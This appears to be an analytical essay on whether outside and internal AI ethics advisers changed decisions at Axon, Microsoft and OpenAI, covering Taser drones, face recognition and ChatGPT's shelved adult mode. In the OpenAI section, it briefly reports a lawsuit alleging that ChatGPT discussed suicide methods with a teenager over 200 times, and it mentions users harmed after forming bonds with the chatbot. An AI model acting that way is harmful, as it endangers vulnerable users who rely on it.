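In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. The four in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. Some of them especially valued the requirement that lawmakers approve each deployment.

The eight members in the majority doubted that the safeguards would work in American policing. The country has some 18,000 police agencies, many of which fail to enforce their own rules, and officers who break those rules almost never pay damages themselves. Officers dismissed by one force often find work at another. The majority also feared that Axon would open a market for armed drones to less scrupulous competitors. The two sides disagreed less about the pilot than about what would follow it. A trial in carefully chosen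 cities might well have gone smoothly, but it would have provided little evidence of how a badly run police force would use the same drone five years later.

### The school announcement

Events then moved quickly.

- **May 2022:** The board votes against the pilot and begins work on a public report, which Axon has agreed to let it publish.
- **24 May:** A gunman kills 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.
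- **2 June:** Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announces that it has begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools.
- **5 June:** Smith pauses the project.
- **6 June:** Nine of the twelve board members publish their resignation statement.

The date of the pause comes from Barrett (2022), *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. An Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, gives Monday 6 June instead. The difference matters little, because Smith's statement already expressed regret that members had withdrawn.

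Axon told the board about the school plan only shortly before going public. Friedman later said, "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board. Members had briefly discussed school shootings during their review of ION but had never evaluated the idea or proposed safeguards for it. The new plan was also much bigger than the old one. Drones would sit in school ceilings until a teacher pressed a panic button, and then a remote pilot would fly them using cameras throughout the building.

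Smith had been arguing for something like this since his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. In Axon's press release, which Barrett quoted, he argued that only another person with a gun could currently stop a mass shooter, and that people needed better options. He compared drones to fire sprinklers, which are already in the building when a fire starts. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* reports that he estimated, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, that 50 to 100 drones would cost as much as one armed guard. A person would always decide whether to fire. He told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He wanted to start a public conversation while people were looking for answers.

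His point about Uvalde is the strongest part of his case, because a drone pilot in another building has no reason to fear being shot and so no reason to wait. But the former board members doubted that the drone would work once it arrived. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and a drone cannot open doors, though Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door. The members also expected schools to use the new cameras to punish pupils for minor offences, and they cited research that Black students are four times more likely to attend heavily monitored schools.

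The former members accused Axon of breaking its promise to consult them before a launch. Axon had not launched the drone, but its operating principles also covered technologies it was merely "considering", and by 2 June it had gone well beyond considering this one. A few hours' or days' notice of the announcement did not give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons of putting weapons in schools.

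### What stopped the drone

The board's advice did not stop the announcement. Axon had known of the vote for weeks, and its advisers also pleaded with it privately. After the announcement, the board publicly rebuked the company, and Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. He paused the project only when most of the board was leaving.

That sequence suggests that the resignations halted the project after the vote and the rebuke had failed to. Axon was also under public pressure. EFF had urged people to challenge Smith during the Reddit session, and afterwards thanked them for helping to halt the project. Smith credited the public discussion with giving him a "deeper appreciation" of the issues. Because the resignations generated much of the bad publicity, nobody can say with confidence what effect either would have had alone. The board's advice still mattered indirectly.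 The nine resignations were newsworthy, but it was more damaging that the board had spent a year on a milder version of the drone and had voted against even that.

Smith complained that the members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". This is only partly fair, because although some of their questions about the school plan were technical, such as the one about doors, the majority's main objections to the police pilot concerned how police forces behave, which Axon could not have fixed by redesigning a drone. Friedman asked what the hurry was, since by Axon's own best estimate the product was a couple of years away.

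Axon lost very little by pausing the school drone. Smith told Police Magazine that it was "an idea, not a product, and it's a long way off". Pausing an idea is much easier than withdrawing something that customers have already bought. The members gave up their access to the company in exchange for a delay, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

### The successor council and the drone business

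In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. It replaced the ethics board and a separate group of community representatives that Axon had set up at the board's urging. The Markup's September 2023 investigation, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, found the council weaker than the old board in several ways. The council advised on "a limited number of products per year", and an Axon executive vice president led it. Axon called the council independent but would not make its members available for interviews. The company's website had no council reports or operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

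The new council may have given good advice in private, but the old board's public reports let outsiders compare its recommendations with what Axon did, and its published principles let them notice when Axon broke one. Axon did not say whether it had consulted the new council on armed drones.

Axon was promoting weaponised drones again at its conference in January 2023, seven months after the pause. That April it wrote about adding "less-lethal robotic payloads" to its robots over the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. Sky-Hero already sold a device meant to disorient people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

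Some shareholders objected, including the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes non-violence. It proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones, and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council. Axon responded with an estimate that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings in a Washington Post database. It did not share the analysis with The Markup, so outsiders could not check how often a drone would have arrived in time. Even if the figure is right, it applies to the police drone that the board had studied, not to drones in schools.

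Axon said in 2023 that it had shipped no Taser drones, had none for sale and would never build lethal ones. It said interest was greatest among public safety agencies, which suggests that it had moved back towards the police version. Its ordinary drone business has grown much larger since. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Selling drones that reach emergencies quickly is different from arming them, so the deal is no evidence that Axon has revived the Taser version, though it means Axon would have many more customers for one.

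### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

For three and a half years after the board ended, Axon kept to the advice it had accepted in 2019 against putting face recognition on body cameras. In the first week of December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing the technology on Axon cameras. About 50 officers took part, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as being dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. It did not alert the officers wearing the cameras. Trained colleagues checked possible matches later at the station.

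Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", and Axon (2025) said it was "not a launch". Smith said that face recognition had become significantly more accurate since 2019, and that testing outside the United States would show what safeguards the technology needed.

Friedman was not persuaded. "A pilot is a great idea," he told the Associated Press, but he saw none of the transparency or accountability that should come with one. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he thought that neither a police force nor its supplier should make such a decision without local legislators.

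Part of the dispute is over what Edmonton's overseers had approved. The city's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, since it was only a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the force's privacy assessment on the day of the public announcement. She said the police needed her approval, but they disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later reported that the supplier was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias, though the company has since passed an independent assessment by the British Standards Institution.

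The board's 2019 conditions provide a fair standard for the trial, because Axon had said it was acting on the board's recommendation.

| What the board wanted first | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said accuracy had improved significantly, but Friedman was still asking Axon to publish its evaluations |
| Equal performance across races and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
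| An open, democratic decision | The police commission did not object, but the privacy commissioner had not finished her review and Friedman saw no debate among legislators |
| Evidence of benefits | The trial was meant to help gather it |
| Limits on what police can do with the software | Police used set watch lists, and the software searched only when officers were recording |

The second row is the most awkward for Axon. The board had called unequal accuracy a "complete non-starter", and the company's own statement suggests the problem remained. The fourth row is more forgivable, because it is hard to learn whether a tool helps the police without trying it, and a trial in which officers receive no alerts is relatively cautious. But the software still scanned the faces of passers-by who had not agreed to take part.

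The test was due to finish at the end of December. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that in April 2026 McLeod was still reviewing the project, and that newly released documents had raised concerns that their wording could allow sensitive data to be shared. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab argued that the trial had no legal basis. The chair of the police commission disputed this, and expected a report from the police before they took any further step. In November 2026 the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) still described real-time face scanning on body cameras as limited and controversial.

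The practical obstacles to face recognition on body cameras are shrinking, however. In 2019 the board noted that weak batteries would force officers to switch face recognition on case by case, which gave police forces a chance to require a reason or a supervisor's permission. The Body 5 camera, which Axon (2026) announced in October, has a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

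Axon kept face recognition off working officers' cameras for almost six and a half years. It can argue that it still hasn't broken its promise, since Smith had ruled out only selling the technology, and only "at this time". The board had intended to reconsider the question itself once the software was accurate and fair enough. By 2025 the board no longer existed, so Friedman took his objections to a reporter.

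## Microsoft's Aether Committee

Microsoft chose its own employees to advise it, whereas DeepMind Health and Axon recruited outsiders. In 2016 its president, Brad Smith, and Eric Horvitz, the director of its research labs, founded the Aether Committee, whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Microsoft's *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI* (2023) dates the founding to 2017, which the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website gives as the committee's first year of work. Aether still exists, unlike the outside panels at Google, DeepMind and Axon, but it no longer runs the reviews that made it influential.

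### Working groups and advice to executives

Aether's members came from Microsoft's research, engineering, ethics, law and policy teams. They formed working groups on subjects such as bias, sensitive uses of AI, and how well people can understand an AI system's results. The company later counted six groups, which also built tools and wrote guidance for engineers.

The working group on sensitive uses took difficult cases to the full committee. When a case raised a new question, Aether brought it to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, and often gave them several options with the trade-offs of each. That is a sensible way to brief executives, but it makes Aether's influence hard to trace, because whatever the executives choose will probably match one of the options.

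In 2017 the same working group proposed criteria for deciding which AI applications needed a special review before deployment. Microsoft adopted the criteria, which have changed little since.

### How the review became a release gate

In 2019 Microsoft moved these reviews into a new Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel. She described the office in ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* as the "governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. Her staff wrote company-wide rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and Microsoft (2022) published the second version that June. The rules make the review a release gate, meaning a required step that a product must pass before the company can launch or sell it. Combined with Microsoft's training materials, they show how a case proceeds:

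1. Early in development, the product team completes an impact assessment of how the system could affect people and society. Reviewers must approve it before development starts.
2. The team checks for three triggers: a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Any one of them makes the system a "sensitive use". Sales staff apply the same test to customers' requests.
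3. The team reports a sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI. A specially appointed colleague, called a Responsible AI Champ, helps to gather the facts and looks for similar cases in the past.
4. If there is no precedent, a group of experts discusses the case. For some time after 2019 this was still Aether's working group, which could refer a case to the full committee.
5. The Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most novel and significant cases.
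6. The team may have to add safeguards, train users or narrow the project, or the reviewers may advise it not to proceed.

Product teams must follow the requirements that come out of a review, but top executives can still decide a major case as they like. If a sensitive system fails its own release criteria for human oversight, the team must agree a plan with the Office for managing the gap "until it can be closed", but the standard does not automatically stop the launch. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* described the sensitive-uses team's work as "hands-on counseling".

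### Sales that Microsoft says it refused

On 9 April 2018, at a conference in Pittsburgh, Horvitz said that Aether "has teeth". He told the audience that "significant sales have been cut off" and that other customers had to accept written limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. GeekWire reported that he named no customers. When it asked for details, Microsoft sent a general description of the committee. CIO Dive clarified that Horvitz was talking about potential customers whose plans conflicted with Microsoft's human rights commitments, which suggests that the company had turned away new business rather than cut off existing users. Both outlets relied on the same speech by the committee's own chairman, so they confirm that he made the claim, but not which sales Microsoft lost or what they were worth.

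Smith gave a more specific example at Stanford University a year later. A California law enforcement agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," he said, according to Claims Journal (2019). Microsoft refused because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men, and would have led police to hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately often. Smith said the company had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit group Freedom House rated "not free", but had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison.

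In a post for Microsoft (2021), Crampton attributed the California refusal to the sensitive-uses review and wrote that the company had drawn this red line "as early as 2018", when Aether still ran the reviews. A training course, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes what looks like the same case. A law enforcement agency asked for face recognition to use in traffic stops, to check people into prison and to identify prisoners as they moved around inside. Aether's working group judged the traffic-stop use premature but allowed a trial version of the two prison uses, provided that people stayed in control and that the agency trained its staff and consulted Microsoft again before expanding the system.

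The two accounts do not fully agree. The course includes the Office of Responsible AI in the review, although the Office did not exist in 2018. Its ending is also milder than Smith's, because the customer itself "decided not to pursue" the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns. But in both versions Aether gave specific advice, a customer wanted the product, and Microsoft did not supply it. On the scale of outcomes, the traffic stops count as a cancellation and the prison as changed conditions.

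If Microsoft's account is accurate, this is stronger evidence of influence than anything from DeepMind's reviewers, since the company gave up a sale. But the evidence depends almost entirely on Microsoft's word. A spokesman declined to name the prospective customers, so reporters could not ask the agency how close it had been to buying or whether it had other reasons for not going ahead. Smith was also campaigning for face recognition laws at the time, and the story helped his case.

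### The face and voice tools of 2022

The changes that Microsoft announced on 21 June 2022 are much easier to confirm, because they affected products on public sale. The company withdrew the features of its Azure Face service that were supposed to detect emotions, and those that estimated gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Customers now had to apply for permission to identify people by face or voice, or to use Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real speaker. Existing face recognition customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval. Fortune (2022) reported the changes the same day.

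Microsoft still let everyone use software that only detects a face, as it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It also kept the withdrawn technology for products such as Seeing AI, its app for people with visual impairments, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Scraps Facial Recognition Tools As Part Of An AI Ethics Overhaul*.

Outsiders can see that the products changed, but they have only Microsoft's explanation of why. Crampton (2022), writing for Microsoft, partly credits the sensitive-uses review for the controls on Custom Neural Voice, which included technical measures to ensure that the speaker took part in creating the synthetic voice. Microsoft then applied similar controls to face recognition. But she describes the end of emotion recognition as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the new standard. Experts "inside and outside the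 company" had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that inferences from faces may not hold across different groups of people.

The post did not mention Aether. Microsoft was already selling emotion recognition when Horvitz gave his speech in 2018, so the committee and the product coexisted for at least four years. Aether may have argued against the product throughout, but outside scientific criticism could have been enough to end it. The withdrawal of emotion recognition was a later reversal, while the controls on voice and face recognition count as changed conditions.

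### What the number of reviews can show

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the sensitive-uses team had processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some independence. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, about a fifth of them in healthcare and life sciences. The Office had handled just over 200 cases in its first 18 months, so the annual rate has roughly tripled.

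These figures show that employees use the process, but not how often it changes a product. In its account of the reviews, Microsoft doesn't give the number of refusals, delays or added conditions. Google also left these out when it counted its internal reviews in 2018. Some of the 1,900 submissions may have led to long arguments, while others may have needed only a ruling from an earlier case. The process also relies on teams to report their own projects, so the total leaves out any they failed to report. Submissions may have increased only because Microsoft makes more AI products than it did in 2019.

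The case studies published with the figures do not show that a review can stop a product's release. They cover products such as an image generator and Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, and Microsoft released both. A detailed account of a product that Microsoft abandoned after a review would be better evidence.

### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

In March 2023 Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, whose engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams turn the company's principles into design choices. The team was separate from Aether and did not run the sensitive-uses reviews. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee recalled that colleagues would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

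The team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that followed the cuts. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. The remaining members learned on a video call on 6 March that the team would be eliminated. One employee said the decision had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

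The team's last big dispute concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text. In a 2022 memo, its researchers warned that a user could type an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", and get an image almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy those artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. It did not specify the modifications, so both accounts could be true, but at most the advice led to some unknown change in the tool.

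Crampton answered the wider criticism on 1 May in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that the final closure affected seven people, and that Microsoft had already moved other members into design and user research teams. Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. In her view, a single team could never have upheld the company's principles across all its products.

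This is a reasonable argument, since a designer inside a product team hears about plans sooner than a central adviser does. But that designer answers to a manager with a launch date, and the headcount of 350 does not show how many of them could say no. Crampton also stressed the seniority of the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the whole programme. Its chairs were Smith and Scott, and Scott was one of the two executives who, by Montgomery's account, were demanding speed. A council this senior can stop a product, but Scott would have to slow down launches he was pushing for.

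### Aether in 2026

Aether still exists, but its role is narrower than before. Horvitz remains its chair. The committee advises executives, engineers and the Office of Responsible AI on new problems, but it does not run the sensitive-uses reviews or enforce the standard.

Much of Aether's work now consists of "Laser" studies, in which experts from across Microsoft spend weeks or months examining a technology that could be disruptive. They studied early versions of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. Few advisory bodies see products that early. Horvitz's website says that such studies recommended safeguards, but doesn't say which ones the teams adopted.

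An older Aether project had a more visible effect. In 2019 a team began working on ways to certify where a picture or video came from. This led to a partnership with the BBC, CBC and The New York Times, and later to Content Credentials, an industry standard for labelling where media comes from. By April 2025 every picture from Bing Image Creator carried these credentials, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The labels don't stop users from copying an artist's style, but outsiders can trace this product change back to Aether.

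The committee has become less prominent in Microsoft's descriptions of how it governs AI. In 2023 Crampton listed Aether among the groups represented on the Responsible AI Council. The governance section of the 2026 transparency report covers the council, division leaders, the network of champions and a committee of the board of directors, but not Aether. The Office of Responsible AI has also moved closer to Aether's remaining role, starting its own programme in 2025 to study new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember past conversations or operate a computer by themselves.

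## OpenAI's well-being council and the shelved adult mode

Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI recruited outsiders. On 14 October 2025 it announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotic conversations to adults. The council reportedly opposed this "adult mode" unanimously in January 2026, and OpenAI shelved it in March. OpenAI had several other reasons to stop, so the council's opposition may not have been decisive.

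### Why OpenAI set up the council

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The day they sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises "weigh heavily on us". The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children and teenagers.

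OpenAI first described the council a week after the lawsuit, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it had begun convening the experts earlier that year, so the lawsuit may have hastened the announcement without prompting the idea. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". This is partly a promise not to shift responsibility onto the advisers, but it also means that they could not block any decision.

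Three members specialised in children: David Bickham, who studies social media and young people's mental health at Boston Children's Hospital; Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at the non-profit everyone.AI; and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College and David Mohr of Northwestern University study or build technology for mental health. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* also lists Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

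In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and said it would share the results of the work. It did not say whether members could publish their advice, and it accepted no duty to respond to that advice, which usually means answering in public and with reasons.

ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reported that critics had noticed none of the eight members was a specialist in suicide prevention. This gap was awkward for a company facing the Raine lawsuit. Suicide prevention has its own methods, such as safety planning during a crisis and follow-up messages one to three days later. The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, asks AI companies to build such methods into their products in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*.

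OpenAI also consulted a separate network of more than 250 physicians. Some of them, including psychiatrists, helped shape and test ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. But this network was not the body OpenAI briefed on adult mode in January.

### Altman's case for treating adults as adults

OpenAI was considering whether to allow erotica long before it had a council. In a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, the company wrote that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly" allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said people should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but that deepfakes were "out of the question", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

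Altman's post of 14 October 2025 made this a product, to launch in December for verified adults only. He argued that OpenAI had been cautious because of worries about unhealthy attachments to AI, and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his employees. If they did not know of the announcement, the council's members probably did not either, although they had met OpenAI's staff in person the week before.

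The critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He compared erotic chats to R-rated films, which society lets adults watch but restricts for children. He said giving people a lot of freedom in how they used AI was an important part of OpenAI's mission, but that the company would still forbid content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently.

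This argument is serious because adults can buy an erotic novel without a psychologist's approval, and a company that refuses to write one for them is making a moral choice on their behalf. But the comparison with films works better for explicit content than for the council's main worry, a continuing relationship with a chatbot, because a film does not reply to viewers or adapt to what they want. Altman also had a commercial motive, since the Journal reported that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue.

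### What the council objected to

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. When it briefed the council in January, every member objected. The Decoder describes this as a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning, so it is unclear whether the members voted formally. Both outlets relied on the Journal's report, and neither named a council member as its source. The Journal reported that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead despite its concerns.

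The council's first argument was that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This concern applies to adults as well as teenagers, so even a perfect age check would not have resolved it. OpenAI employees reportedly had similar worries, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and neglect of real relationships.

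OpenAI later said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats. This lack of evidence weakens the council's prediction somewhat, and Altman's confidence in October at least as much, because he was proposing to change the product.

The second argument was that minors would find ways to get access. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and its spokesperson called this smut rather than pornography. The limit would have prevented ChatGPT from making fake sexual pictures of real people. It would not have kept minors out, and it would have done little to prevent dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

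### What the 12 percent error rate means

ChatGPT uses people's behavior, such as the kinds of questions they ask, to estimate whether they are under 18. The Journal reported that at one point the software mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have classified about 12 million of them as adults.

This differs from the chance that someone classified as an adult is really a child. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million total weekly users. If 800 million of them were adults and the software recognised every one, the 12 million misclassified minors would make up about 1.5 percent of the 812 million people it treated as adults.

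The Next Web reports that the software might misclassify about 10 percent of all users. That figure would include adults mistaken for children, an error that does not expose children to erotica. The 12 percent figure is more useful here because it covers only minors.

The number of children using adult mode might have been much lower than 12 million, because many would never have asked for erotica and the software may have improved since the measurement. ChatGPT's app code also indicated that OpenAI planned a separate age verification step for adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. But teenagers who badly wanted access could have tried to pass for adults or borrowed someone else's account.

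OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. That may well be true, but when 100 million children use the product, even an ordinary error rate affects a very large number of them.

### From delay to indefinite hold

OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January briefing. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy work, left the company early in 2026, soon after raising concerns about the plan. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false".

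In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". In mid-March Futurism, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month. The company told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time".

News spread on 26 March, after a Financial Times report, that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that the company also said it wanted to focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests". The same week, OpenAI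 announced the closure of Sora, its video app, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

Unnamed people also told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and that some employees doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. A senior employee who had left over the issue told the newspaper that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

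The engineers were also struggling to make the models produce sexual content reliably, after training earlier ones to avoid it. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

### Whether the council made the difference

If the Journal's account is right, the council does well on the first three of the four questions. Its advice concerned a specific product and reached OpenAI two months before the company decided to shelve it. OpenAI had clearly been planning to release the product, and it changed course. The fourth question, whether another cause would have been enough, is much harder to answer.

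| Possible cause | Where the evidence comes from | What would show that it was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The council's advice | The Journal's account of the January briefing, with no member named as a source | Internal messages in which executives reconsidered the launch because of the briefing |
| Staff objections | Unnamed people and one former employee, quoted without a name | Evidence that executives expected important staff to leave |
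| Investor objections | Unnamed people | Dated requests from investors, followed by a change of plan |
| Training problems | Unnamed people | Test results showing that the filters failed and that engineers had no fix in sight |
| Errors in the age check | The Journal's figure, plus OpenAI's public defence of its software | An accuracy target for launch that the software missed |
| Retreat to core products | OpenAI's own statements | A decision to cut all side projects, whatever their risks |

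The timing suggests that the council's advice was not enough by itself to stop adult mode. OpenAI had known of the objections since January but was still preparing to launch in mid-March. The retreat to core products fits the timing better, because OpenAI closed Sora in the same week. But Sora was already on the market and used a lot of computing power, so OpenAI may have had different reasons for dropping Sora and adult mode.

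The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode is the reason OpenAI gave, that it wanted research on emotional attachment before deciding about the product. The council's first argument was about emotional attachment, and a company that only wanted to save engineers' time would not need that research. But employees had also raised the issue, and promising research is a dignified way to abandon an embarrassing plan.

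The council may also have influenced OpenAI through the press. Its objections became public in mid-March, less than two weeks before OpenAI shelved the feature, and investors may well have complained after reading about a "sexy suicide coach." In that case, the leak would have had more effect than the briefing. The dates of the investors' complaints would help settle this, but they are not public.

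News reports differ on how much credit the advisers deserve. The Next Web includes them among those who revolted, while Sriram's Reuters report and the AFP story in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mention only employees and investors. All three were summarising the Financial Times, so the newspaper's sources may not have considered the council especially important.

If OpenAI fixes the filters and the age check and then launches adult mode without publishing any research on attachment, the council's first argument probably wasn't what stopped the earlier launch. For now, the council plausibly contributed to the decision, but nobody has shown that OpenAI needed its advice to make it. OpenAI gave a mixture of safety and business reasons for shelving adult mode. By contrast, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the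 company cited safety concerns when it withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026.

OpenAI has postponed adult mode but not permanently dropped it, so the outcome counts as a delay. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have launched it since.

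### Parental controls and the teen version

The council's members can more plausibly claim some influence over the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. These let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off certain features and get an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI says it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the alerts.

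The advice was fairly specific and came before the controls launched. But OpenAI had already decided to build them, and it has not published an earlier draft of the alerts for comparison. If the company's account is accurate, this counts as changed conditions, though the change was about as modest as the new alert button in DeepMind's Streams app. The change also came from informal consultation, since OpenAI released the controls before it formally launched the council.

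The members kept working with OpenAI after the January dispute. In late February the company said they were helping with a feature that became Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user nominate someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A trained reviewer checks each case before OpenAI sends an alert. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) that the council had informed the work, along with the company's physicians and the American Psychological Association. De Choudhury praised the feature in the same post, but neither she nor OpenAI identified anything the council had changed.

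There is even less evidence that the council influenced ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The chatbot must not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address the same danger the council reportedly described in January, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits "guidance from experts" without mentioning the council. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told the Associated Press that "we" had identified the cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the chatbot, which suggests that her own staff did much of the work. The council may have helped indirectly, because the teen version builds on the parental controls.

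Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI still estimates users' ages instead of verifying them. A teenager misclassified as an adult therefore gets the ordinary ChatGPT. That error is less serious while adult mode is on hold, because the ordinary version also restricts erotica.

Even teenagers whom the software classifies correctly may not be safe. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). It would be unfair to blame the council for this without knowing whether OpenAI consulted it.

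OpenAI has not announced the end of the council, but the Trusted Contact post in May is the latest clear public sign of its work. By June 2026 the company's page about the council listed six members instead of eight. Johansen and Przybylski were missing, and OpenAI gave no reason on the page.

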